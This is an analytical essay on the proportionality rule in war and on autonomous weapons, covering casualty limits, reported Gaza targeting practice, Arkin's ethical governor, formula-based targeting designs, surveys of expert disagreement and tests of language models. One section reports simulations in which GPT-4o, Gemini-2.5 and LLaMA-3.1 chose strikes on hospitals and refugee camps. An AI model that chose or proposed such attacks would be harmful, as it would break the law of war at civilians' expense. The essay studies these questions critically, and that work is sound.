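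The Pentagon removed numerical casualty limits from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and officials and campaigners later discussed whether to restore them or use a non-numerical measure. Without a published limit, a commander can still require senior approval for a strike, but outsiders have no number by which to judge whether the rules have loosened.

### Limits reported in Gaza

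The Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender to *+972 Magazine* in 2024 also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking fighter. On several occasions, they said, it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. Before the war, they said, the army had not accepted any civilian deaths when it targeted low-ranking fighters.

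In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the *New York Times* reported similar numbers. They found that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that in earlier wars the limit had seldom reached 10. From November 2023 the army halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, does not approve strikes by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the *New York Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. This acknowledgement supports the reports that the rules became looser, but it does not show whether officers treated 20 as an upper bound for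 an individual judgment or as permission to skip that judgment. If they used a standard allowance for every low-ranking fighter, they did not make the comparison the law requires.

The reported way of counting civilians was also crude. According to the officers, software multiplied the number of people who normally lived in a house by the share of the neighbourhood that had not evacuated. If half the neighbourhood had left, a building with 30 residents would count as 15 and fall within a limit of 20. But families tend to leave or stay together, so an estimate that was accurate across the neighbourhood could be badly wrong for a single building, which might be empty or still hold all 30 residents.

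### Why a strike under the limit can still be disproportionate

A casualty limit does not reflect the military advantage of a strike. Suppose a strike needs higher approval only if it is expected to kill more than ten civilians. A strike expected to kill eight civilians and one off-duty fighter would not need that approval, although it is probably disproportionate. Approval would be needed for a strike expected to kill twelve civilians while destroying a missile that would otherwise hit a crowded city, although that strike may well be lawful.

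Gillard points out that authorisation from a higher rank may produce a better assessment but cannot make a disproportionate attack lawful. The casualty limit counts only people whom the blast would kill, while the proportionality rule also covers destroyed homes and deaths from damaged water supplies.

Casualty limits per strike do not cap total civilian deaths either. Under a limit of ten, a thousand strikes could each kill five people and comply, though together they would kill 5,000. In 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of attacks, each close to unlawful, might be unlawful when taken together, but the idea has attracted little support. An army that wants to limit total deaths has to do so through its own policy, for example by lowering the limit per strike as deaths accumulate.

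Some armies use a matrix that rates both civilian harm and military advantage as low, medium or high. According to Gisel, a strike with high expected harm and low advantage immediately counts as excessive, while other combinations may go to a more senior officer. The matrix is closer to the legal rule than a casualty limit is, because it includes both harm and advantage. But an officer who wants to strike can still raise a target's advantage rating from "low" to "medium", and the matrix has no independent measure of advantage to check that rating against.

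## Writing the proportionality test as a rule for machines

A commander can decide that a bridge is not worth ten civilian lives without explaining how the two compare, but software needs a procedure for comparing them. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that different people can estimate the civilian harm, value the military advantage and judge whether the harm is excessive, since commanders already rely on analysts' harm estimates. A machine could therefore do one of these tasks and leave the others to people.

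### Three tasks and the data they need

Estimating harm is the part of the proportionality test that best suits a machine, because predicting whether a bomb will bring down a house is mostly physics. The program can use the data on weapons, buildings and occupants that military analysts already use. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could make such estimates. For slower harm, such as deaths after a power cut, Zając proposes that staff load the weapon with a map of power stations, water plants and hospitals and restrict attacks near them, though this would protect only the places staff know about.

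Valuing the military advantage is harder. Sensors can show a target's type, its direction and how many others are nearby, but not whether the attacker's plan for next week depends on the road the target is blocking. Zając points out that soldiers often lack this information too. A tank crew usually fires at another tank because it might kill them, without knowing how destroying it will affect the campaign.

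In *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Van den Boogaard thinks complex algorithms may become able to assess what destroying a target would contribute. But he thinks the weapons have only tactical information, and that headquarters would have to supply the rest.

A program can check whether harm is excessive with one line of code once someone has supplied a limit, but no sensor can measure what that limit should be. Developers could train a program to estimate it from past human verdicts, but Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could assemble a good enough collection of solved cases.

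### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known early design is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and can block or change the attack. Its name comes from the device that limits a steam engine's speed. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype in 2009 and tested it on a simulated drone.

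It first turns sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's orders, and any match blocks the attack. It then checks that some order requires the attack, and holds fire if none does.

The governor considers proportionality only after that. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target, searches for release points that break no prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected damage. People have already rated the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table sets the damage permitted for each rating, with none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the expected damage exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and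 if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was on its list of cultural sites. The decision did not depend on whether mourners were present, so the prohibition would not have stopped an attack on the same gathering in an ordinary field.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which counted as low damage. The drone also carried four small missiles. In the invented weapon data, the bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away and a missile only up to 20. The bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. Each missile had a 20 per cent chance, so all four would have had about a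 59 per cent chance if the shots were independent. The governor never evaluated the missiles, because it stops at the first weapon whose damage the table allows. The duty of precautions applies even when the harm would be proportionate, so a lawyer would want to know whether a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy was good enough to use the missiles instead and spare the taxi.

Another flaw in the table is that it sets no limit on civilian harm for the most important targets, because level 5 permits "high" damage, the top grade. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical, and a real table could add a ceiling. The design also assumes that the sensors can distinguish fighters from civilians with a known degree of certainty, which is a large assumption in a town.

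### A targeting system built from legal tests

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, replace the table with a ratio. They base their system on the procedure NATO staff use to plan attacks, with a separate module for each step. A commander could use the whole system or only part of it, such as the module that advises on proportionality.

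The system works on "decisions", each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It handles them in this order:

1. One module lists the available decisions, and another removes those aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
2. A prediction module lists the possible results of each remaining decision, with their probabilities.
3. An evaluation module scores every result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians.
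4. The system multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products, which gives an expected advantage and an expected harm.
5. Separate modules test each decision for proportionality, for the least harm, against weapons treaties and against the commander's goals.
6. The system ranks the decisions that pass every test by military advantage.

Machine learning may do the predicting and scoring, but Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules for the legal tests so that an investigator can see why a decision passed. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, give the clearest version of the proportionality rule:

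expected harm / expected advantage ≤ k.

The coefficient p is the highest ratio of harm to advantage that is not excessive, and neither paper proposes a number for it. The 2023 paper's version of the rule differs from this one and, taken literally, would reject a strike for offering too much military advantage. The error is harmless in a journal, but it shows why someone has to test such a rule on simple cases before anyone builds it into a weapon.

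The modules can also conflict. The test for least harm accepts only the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a small missile has an expected advantage of 1 and an expected harm of 0.1, a ratio of 0.1, while a bomb has an advantage of 4.5 and a harm of 0.9, a ratio of 0.2. If the commander's goals require an advantage of at least 3, the missile is too weak to meet them and the bomb fails the test for least harm. The system would report that no lawful attack can achieve the goals, even if the bomb was the only weapon that could. Applying the commander's goals first would solve this.

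Zurek and colleagues say that scoring is the main difficulty and that balancing the scores is comparatively simple. They suggest two ways to obtain the scores: experts could write a formula based on factors such as the weapon and the number of soldiers and civilians, or people could score many imagined results and a program could learn to imitate their scoring. Both methods rely on human opinion, but Zurek and colleagues leave open whether that amounts to human control.

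### A worked example

Suppose a rule allows a strike if the expected civilian deaths are at most k times the target's value. A commander gives a rocket launcher a value of 4, and software estimates that striking it would kill five civilians. If k is 1, the limit is four deaths and the rule forbids the strike. If k is 1.5, the limit is six and the rule allows the same strike. The rule starts to allow it when k reaches 1.25.

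An officer who wants the strike can raise the launcher's value from 4 to 5 instead of raising k, because a limit of five then permits the strike. Doubling every target's value has the same effect as doubling k, so two armies could agree on k and still allow very different strikes. An agreement would also have to cover the scale used to value targets.

The chance of success matters too. If the bomb has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, the expected advantage falls to 2.4. Even with k at 1.5, the limit drops to 3.6 deaths and the rule forbids the strike.

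Now compare two strikes on the launcher, both with k at 1. One will certainly kill three people. The other has a one-in-ten chance of killing 30, perhaps because a crowded bus sometimes stops nearby, and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of three, so the rule allows both. Other ways of scoring the harm separate them:

| Way of scoring harm | Three deaths for certain | One-in-ten chance of 30 deaths | Limit for a target worth 4 |
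|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Worst possible number of deaths | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| Expected square of the number of deaths | 9 | 90 | 16 |

The first two scores allow both strikes, while the last two allow only the one with the certain loss. Over hundreds of strikes, both kinds would kill about the same number of people, which is the case for treating them alike. But a commander who launched ten of the risky strikes would have a 65 per cent chance of killing 30 people at least once. The probabilities of rare events are also harder to check than those of ordinary ones, so the figure of one in ten could easily be wrong. A sensible rule would limit expected deaths and, separately, the chance of a very high toll.

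Leaving out unlikely results altogether is risky. Zurek and colleagues would let the system ignore results with an extremely low probability if it needs to save computing time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a dam and drowning 3,000 people has an expected toll of three deaths. A program that ignored anything less likely than one in a hundred would count that toll as zero.

### Winter's calculus of lives

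The value of 4 in the example was arbitrary. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter proposes deriving such values from the utilitarian philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who judged an act by adding up the pleasures and pains it caused. Winter regards the proportionality rule as already utilitarian, with military gain in place of pleasure and civilian harm in place of pain.

Winter's scheme first lists every gain and harm from an attack. If an army counts the benefit to the whole operation, it must also count long-term effects on civilians, such as lasting injuries and mental illness. The scheme then expresses the gains as lives saved and injuries prevented, so that both sides are in the same unit. The weights are based on Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure or pain larger, which includes intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Lawyers, officers, ethicists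 and officials would set the weights before deployment, and the weapon would do the calculation. Winter notes that governments already put a price on life for other purposes. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at $9.6 million.

If both sides are measured in lives, k is 1. A strike that will kill four civilians is then proportionate if it will save five people, but not if it will save only three. The treaty uses a different test, which forbids only "excessive" harm. Winter would welcome a stricter rule and suggests that states agree to give harm extra weight, but k would then be a policy choice that Bentham's theory does not supply. A full utilitarian sum would also count the enemy soldiers who die, but the proportionality rule leaves them out.

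Lives saved are also hard to estimate. An analyst can at least guess how many people a rocket launcher would kill if it fired at a city tonight. But the number of lives that capturing a hill or destroying a bridge might save depends on the rest of the war, and a careful analyst could defend any estimate from zero to several hundred.

Governments have been reluctant to write such rules even for cars. Winter describes a German expert commission that allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of injuries but barred them from considering people's age or sex. The commission thought that no general rule could settle in advance a choice between one life and another, and wanted the car to hand control back to the driver. Winter acknowledges that a weapon whose communications are jammed cannot hand control to anyone.

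### Zając's three methods

Zając assumes that, for the foreseeable future, machines will not be able to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, and looks for ways to use them that do not require this judgment. The simplest is to send them only where there are no civilians. He thinks this covers most fighting at sea, almost all fighting in the air, and some on land, in places such as deserts, jungles and fortified zones. The weapon would not carry out any attack that might cause more than negligible civilian harm, which amounts to setting k at zero.

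This is the safest of Zając's methods, but he is too confident about using it in the air. A weapon that assumed the sky was empty could shoot down an airliner, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Zając would class that as a failure to distinguish civilians from combatants, which the proportionality test was never meant to prevent. Even so, the method depends on someone correctly identifying who is in the area.

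Another method lets a commander judge one particular target in advance, deciding how much civilian harm its destruction would justify and how long that judgment will hold. The weapon estimates the harm when it arrives and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając compares this to a pilot who takes off with orders not to exceed a certain level of harm. He says a rail link that matters today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

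The most disputed method sets a "price tag" for a type of target. Every few days, staff would decide how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank in a given sector could justify, and weapons would hunt for tanks within that limit. Schmitt and Thurnher made a similar proposal ten years earlier and thought one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. In the worked example, a value of 4 and a k of 1.5 produce a limit of six deaths. The weapon needs only that limit, and the people who set it can debate the value and k before launch.

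Zając's limit on civilian harm reflects only the military value a tank has almost anywhere. If a tank is blocking the road for a major offensive, the weapon won't take this into account and will apply the ordinary limit. He therefore expects these weapons to attack less often than human crews would.

### Weighing with coarse grades

Constitutional courts have a similar problem when a law protects one right by restricting another. The German legal philosopher Alexy (2003) proposed a "weight formula" that needs only rough grades. A judge rates the damage to one principle and the importance of the other as light, moderate or serious, which count as 1, 2 and 4. The judge also grades the evidence on each side as 1 if it is reliable, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. Each principle also has an abstract weight, because some principles, such as life, matter more in general than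 others, such as property. Health warnings on cigarette packets are an easy case because they restrict tobacco companies' freedom only lightly and serve a serious interest in health.

If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out. Applied to a strike, the formula becomes

weight = (grade of harm × evidence of harm) / (grade of advantage × evidence of advantage).

A weight above 1 counts against the strike. Suppose the harm is serious (4) and the evidence for it reliable (1), while the advantage is moderate (2) and the evidence for it only plausible (½). The weight is (4 × 1) / (2 × ½) = 4, so the strike should not go ahead.

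Coarse grades avoid the false precision of decimals that nobody can defend, but the results still depend on the number assigned to each grade. A strike might involve serious harm on plausible evidence and a moderate advantage on reliable evidence. With grades of 1, 2 and 4, the two sides tie. If serious counts as 3 instead of 4, the weight is 0.75 and the strike may go ahead, but if it counts as 5, the weight is 1.25 and the strike may not. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, discusses whether Alexy's grades only rank things or also measure how far apart they are. The formula needs grades that measure distance, because multiplying and dividing mere rankings has no meaning.

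The evidence grades also create an incentive not to investigate. If an army has hardly looked inside a building, its evidence of harm is graded at only ¼, so serious harm counts the same as light harm that is certain. An army using the formula for targeting should discount a doubtful advantage but count doubtful harm at full weight until someone has checked.

Alexy's formula also needs a coefficient. If the abstract weights differ, their ratio serves as k, and a judge or a general has to choose it. *Una vez más*, a Spanish-language article on the formula, adds that the rules of balancing limit discretion but do not rank the options, and that the formula fails to reflect this. That view fits the law of war well, because the treaty prohibits excessive harm and otherwise leaves the decision to the commander. A weight of 1.1 would therefore be a poor reason to call a strike unlawful.

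### Objections and replies

#### No common scale

Critics argue that a ratio makes sense only if both terms are in the same unit, and that deaths and military advantage are not. Zając accepts much of this. He considers it "a marker of insanity" to say that making seven families homeless to save a life is acceptable but making eight homeless is not.

He replies that people can still be sure about extreme cases. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive, and killing one usually is not. If nobody could say even that, human commanders could not apply the rule either. This supports a cautious limit, which only needs to stay on the safe side of the disputed range. It does not support a machine that weighs each case individually, because the machine would need exact answers within that range, where people have none.

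#### Advantage changes with the campaign

In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, a strike that destroys an enemy headquarters and kills five civilians brings more military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already close to defeat. The legal scholar Markus Wagner concludes that nobody can fix the value of a target such as a radar station in advance. Zając replies that the value can be fixed for the next few hours, though not for a whole war, because otherwise armies could not fire torpedoes, which also take time to arrive.

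A short expiry date solves much of the problem, provided that the weapon stops attacking once that date passes. Abandoned equipment is a harder case, because a weapon may not detect that a tank is empty. If one tank in five is abandoned and worthless, the average value of attacking a tank falls from 4 to 3.2. With k at 1.5, the limit falls from 6 deaths to 4.8, and a strike expected to kill five people is no longer allowed. Zając says that commanders must allow for such errors. Lowering the limit is one way to do so, but people can still be killed in attacks on abandoned tanks that achieve almost nothing.

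Schmitt and Thurnher would go further and let the weapon adjust the limit itself. The limit on civilian harm might rise when the weapon detects several tanks together, or fall when a tank is driving away from the front. These adjustments would make the limit more accurate, but an enemy could exploit them by using a few decoys to make one tank look like a group, which would raise the limit.

#### Nobody has agreed on k

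In a case Zając describes, an American captain under fire in Afghanistan with two wounded men fired missiles into a house, killing a mother and child he knew were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' at roughly one to one, which would make two deaths to save two men just about acceptable. Others would set the ratio much lower, and experts who meet to discuss such cases often disagree. The ratio of 15 in Nayak and colleagues' score for cyber weapons amounts to a k of about 0.07, although their units differ from Hurka's.

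The law lets reasonable commanders disagree about what is proportionate, but software changes the effect of a bad choice. When a hundred officers each use their own judgment, some will be too harsh and others too lenient, but when one officer sets k for a thousand weapons, a mistake repeats in every attack. It is better to set k so low that hardly anyone would call the permitted strikes excessive. Zając cites the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who thinks soldiers should attack only when the harm is clearly proportionate. The drawback of a low k is that the weapon will not attack some targets that later kill people.

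#### Rules miss what their authors did not foresee

A list of protected places may omit a clinic that opened yesterday, and a limit for tanks may fail to account for a fuel depot next door. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that human soldiers also miss things, and that the law requires reasonable conduct, not perfection. Zając adds that a pilot who wants a strike to succeed may lower the harm estimate, whereas software has no such motive.

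These replies show that a machine need not be worse than a person on average, but they do not address how differently the two fail. A pilot who sees something strange can hold fire without a rule for it, whereas a program can do so only if it detects that the scene is unfamiliar, and image software often assigns high confidence to wrong answers. The practical answer is to keep such weapons out of unfamiliar places. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that autonomous weapons can comply with the proportionality rule and already do. Even so, it recommends generally barring long-range unsupervised missions in unknown territory and having commanders train on a system before they authorise its use.

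#### Small attacks add up

Van den Boogaard imagines a swarm of drones attacking vehicles in a city. Each attack is proportionate, but together they start fires that cut off every escape route. Suppose 20 drones each attack a target worth 4, with three expected deaths per attack and k set to 1. The total is 60 deaths against a value of 80, which still passes. Attacks that each satisfy the rule can break it together only if the combined deaths or combined value differ from the sum of the individual figures.

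In war, harms and advantages often don't simply add up. If the fires trap and kill another 50 people, the toll rises to 110 and the combined attack fails. The advantage can also shrink as the attack goes on. If the first ten vehicles are worth 4 each and the next ten only 1 each because the enemy is already retreating, the total value is 50 and the original 60 deaths are too many.

The remedy is to give the swarm a shared allowance and have one program, or one commander, estimate the combined harm. This requires a reliable link between the drones. Van den Boogaard wants a constant exchange of data with headquarters, but he notes that the danger of jamming is one reason armies want autonomous weapons. Without a link, staff would have to divide the allowance before launch. Splitting an allowance of 40 deaths among 20 drones would limit each to two, which would forbid every attack in the example.

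### Machines that apply a limit and machines that weigh

Before launch, a commander can be asked how many civilian deaths the weapon's settings allow for each target it might attack. If the commander can give the number, the machine applies a limit that a person has set, but if the number depends on how the software interprets the scene, the proportionality judgment is left to the machine.

By this test, Zając's price tags are limits. Arkin's governor is also a limit if people assign the necessity levels and define the grades of damage in numbers. A weapon that raises its limit for groups of tanks still applies a human limit if a person has set a maximum. In Winter's scheme the weapon does the weighing, because it adds up gains and harms that no person has seen, even though people chose the weights. The system of Zurek and colleagues also does the weighing if a learned model scores the advantage,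 but it would apply a limit if a commander entered the advantage and k by hand.

A weapon that applies a limit on civilian harm needs most of its oversight before launch. Someone who knows enough about the campaign has to approve the limit, the type of target, the area and the expiry time, and record the reasons. Engineers have to show that the harm estimates are accurate in conditions like those of the mission, which they can test by comparing past estimates with what investigators found. During the attack, a person should be on the loop wherever civilians may appear, able to lower the limit or stop the weapon. The human could be out of the loop for a short time in a place with no civilians, if the weapon stops when its time runs out or its sensors fail.

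A weapon that weighs civilian harm against military advantage needs a human in the loop for each attack that may harm civilians. Its harm estimates can be tested in the same way, but the rest of its calculation cannot, because there is no record of correct military values. The person should see the expected harm, the range of possible tolls, the claimed advantage and the value of k separately, because a single verdict of "proportionate" would hide the number most likely to be wrong. Van den Boogaard also wants people in the loop for now, and would never let a machine make operational or strategic decisions without the responsible commander.

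Having a person and a machine weigh proportionality together does not make the judgment reliable. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated an operator and an AI agent who assess proportionality together in a planning cell, with skill levels of 0.50 and 0.40. They began with a lawful balance but lost it when conditions became very uncertain. Expected advantage fell below zero while expected harm stayed high, and only a cap on the machine's autonomy limited that harm. The result is weak evidence about real strikes because the model makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the partners have. It does illustrate why a fixed cap is useful when the weighing goes wrong.

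The treaty does not distinguish between these two kinds of machine. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (Martin, 2025) argues that the law of war needs adjusting for autonomous weapons because proportionality requires complex judgment that depends on context. One useful change would be to make armies record, before each launch, the highest number of civilian deaths the weapon is allowed to cause and the name of the person who set that limit.

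## How far human judges agree and how AI models behave in tests

The obvious standard for testing a machine's proportionality judgments is what human experts would decide, because the outcome of an air strike can't show whether ten civilian deaths were too many for the bridge it destroyed. That standard works only if experts who see the same facts give similar answers.

### How many deaths experts would accept

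In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues put the question to 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment in detail.

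Everyone read about an imaginary war in which country B had invaded country A without justification. After two weeks, A's army had slowed the invaders but not driven them out. In one scenario, A could bomb B's general headquarters, which would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A could bomb a fairly small air base, although B had two other air bases. Both targets stood near a densely populated area, the chance to strike would probably be gone the next day, and no attack that did less harm would bring the same advantage.

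Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if no civilians died, allow it almost regardless of how many died, name the highest acceptable number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers picked the two extremes less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the rule, but they did not agree on how to apply it.

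| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) | People who named a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) | 66 and 69 |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) | 99 and 99 |
| US public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) | 196 and 160 |

A quarter of the academics who named a number would accept no more than 50 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. A few officers gave such large numbers that the officers' average was 11,448, more than 200 times the median.

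Statman and colleagues counted a group's judgments as reasonably reliable if the range of the middle half of its answers was no larger than the median answer. When they divided the experts by nationality, every group failed this test for both targets. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range of 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. American officers did worst, at 5.43 times. Neither an academic's field nor an officer's combat experience made a real difference.

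#### American and Israeli officers

The middle half of the American officers' answers for the headquarters spanned a range of 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The Americans also named higher numbers. In a statistical model of the answers, an American officer who had accepted a given number of deaths was about a quarter as likely as an Israeli officer to stop there. The gap was similar among the academics, with a range of 935 deaths for Americans and 115 for the rest.

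Statman and colleagues suggest that people distinguish less finely between large numbers, so a group that names larger numbers will also disagree more. That can explain only part of the gap, because if disagreement grew in proportion to the numbers, dividing it by the median would have brought the groups close together, but the American officers still stood out.

The officers answered before the war in Gaza began in 2023, and the questions concerned an imaginary war between two states, so their answers do not predict what either army would do in a real war. However, they show that officers from two allied armies can judge very differently even when both armies teach the same rule. A program that imitated one army's officers would therefore fail a test based on the other army's judgments.

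#### What changed the answers

Academics and officers generally accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the proportionality rule implies, but the public did not do so reliably. The officers' median was 50 for both targets, so their difference appears only when each officer's two answers are compared.

The researchers also varied details that should not matter. They changed the order of the scenarios, described the attack as past or future, and told some participants that about 30 civilians would die. They found weak evidence that some of these details affected the academics and the public, but found no such effect among officers.

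#### Limits of the experiment

The table leaves out most of the academics. Only 66 of the 289 named a number for the headquarters, while the others rejected the target, chose an extreme or gave no reasoned answer. Some may have declined because they thought no responsible person could name a figure based on a few paragraphs.

The scenarios also described the military advantage in words. Two experts who apply the same coefficient k, the number of deaths they would accept per unit of military value, will still name different limits if one expects the loss of the headquarters to cripple B's army and the other expects a backup to take over within hours. The experiment therefore measured disagreement about military value and about k together. A follow-up could give everyone the same forecast of the military effects and measure how much of the spread remained.

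Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped experts would supply the coefficient. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he concluded, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

### Facts, politics and hindsight

An earlier experiment, run in 2013 and reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), shows more clearly what influences judgments of proportionality. The researchers asked 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law, to judge a plan to kill two members of Islamic Jihad from the air. Each expert received one of 16 versions of the plan at random. The versions combined four purposes with four levels of risk to other people's rights.

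Experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the strike proportionate if it would prevent a rocket attack than if it punished a past one. Placing the target's car outside Gaza City, where fewer bystanders were in danger, added almost 24 points. Making the expected rocket attack deadlier or the two men more senior had no clear effect, although both changes should increase the military advantage. The wording may partly explain the result for deadliness, because the experts could infer how deadly the attack would be only from the results of a similar one two weeks earlier.

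Politics mattered at least as much. After adjusting for the facts of the case and other differences between respondents, the researchers estimated that right-wing experts would approve a typical plan 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and left-wing experts 52.1 per cent. The experiment could not assign political views at random, so it does not prove that they caused the difference. Right-wing experts were more willing to approve a strike to begin with, but both sides responded to changes in the facts in much the same way.

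The experts' judgments fitted a simple model that adds the effects of purpose and risk, which software could easily copy. But the software would also have to copy someone's baseline willingness to approve strikes. Given identical facts, software trained mainly on verdicts from right-wing lawyers would approve more strikes than software trained on verdicts from left-wing lawyers. Breaking the judgment into steps would not remove the problem. The experts answered separate questions about the plan's purpose, its effectiveness, less harmful alternatives and the final balance, and a verdict that combined all four answers was no less closely tied to their politics.

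Real investigations are another possible source of verdicts, but investigators usually know how the strike turned out. Under the law, they must consider only what the commander could have known. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested whether lay people, legal experts and people with field experience could do this in invented cases. Knowing the outcome, especially the harm to civilians, generally affected their verdicts. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions may have resisted it better than the legal experts.

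Suppose an army expects each of two strikes to kill two civilians. One kills nobody, and the other kills 20 because a family moved in overnight. If investigators condemn only the second, a program trained on their findings will learn to treat bad luck as bad judgment, even though nothing in the files available beforehand distinguished the two strikes. People who set reference verdicts for a machine should therefore see only what was known before the attack.

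### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can already generate an opinion on any proposed strike, and armed forces are buying them for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three general-purpose models from companies with US defence contracts: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

Each of the 90 simulations placed six invented countries in an air conflict, with one model playing all six. In each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, and another program summarised the results for the next turn. The list included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of these hit military targets, five hit objects with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30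 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

To measure tolerance for civilian harm, Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty value. This was the average number of civilians killed in three real events from the previous ten years, found by keyword search in a conflict database. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a power station as 10, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. Military targets had no casualty value.

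| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target attacked | Civilian targets attacked per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

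Deliberately attacking a working hospital or a refugee camp is illegal whatever the military gain, so even Gemini-2.5's rate would disqualify a model from choosing targets alone. But the rates per simulation can mislead, because each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. If the models used all 252, LLaMA-3.1 attacked a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini-2.5 about once in 280. An officer checking the proposals would see mostly lawful or arguable ones between the clear violations, and automation bias tends to grow under those conditions.

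The rise in casualty values is harder to interpret. Suppose a model orders 20 strikes on dual-use targets with an average value of 15. Adding one attack on a hospital raises the average to about 24. A few more attacks on civilian targets late in the simulation could explain the increase, without the model becoming generally more willing to accept incidental harm. Drinkall did find that attacks on civilian targets became more frequent in later turns. The casualty values are also rough, because they don't account for the time of day, warnings or how many people live nearby, and one unusually deadly event can distort an average of three events.

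The simulations did not test proportionality itself. A strike on a power station may be lawful if it brings a large enough military advantage, but the scoring did not count that advantage. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. No human officers played the same game for comparison, and they might also have escalated over 14 turns.

Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The more lasting result is that models behaved very differently in the same scenario. An army that changes supplier or accepts an update may change how often its software proposes an illegal attack, so it should repeat tests like these each time. It should also state each target's military value and have human planners work through the same cases for comparison, since these tests did neither.

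### A simulated planning team

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, mentioned earlier, simulates an operator and an AI agent assessing proportionality together. It does this with equations rather than real people or a real AI model. The equations track six quantities, including the operator's expertise, the operator's trust in the AI and the AI's authority.

The imaginary team has an hour to plan a cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences, and might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. One equation sets how fast the AI gains or loses authority:

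change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness of the situation is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35. The result is 0.18, so the AI gains authority. Later, trust collapses and the AI quickly loses that authority. The model's proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour. The researchers treat this as a reason to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

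The researchers chose the starting values and the weights. If uncertainty had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.25, the first result would be about −0.01, and the AI would begin to lose authority immediately. The figure of 44 per cent therefore depends on one set of assumptions and is not an estimate of how often a real team would judge correctly.

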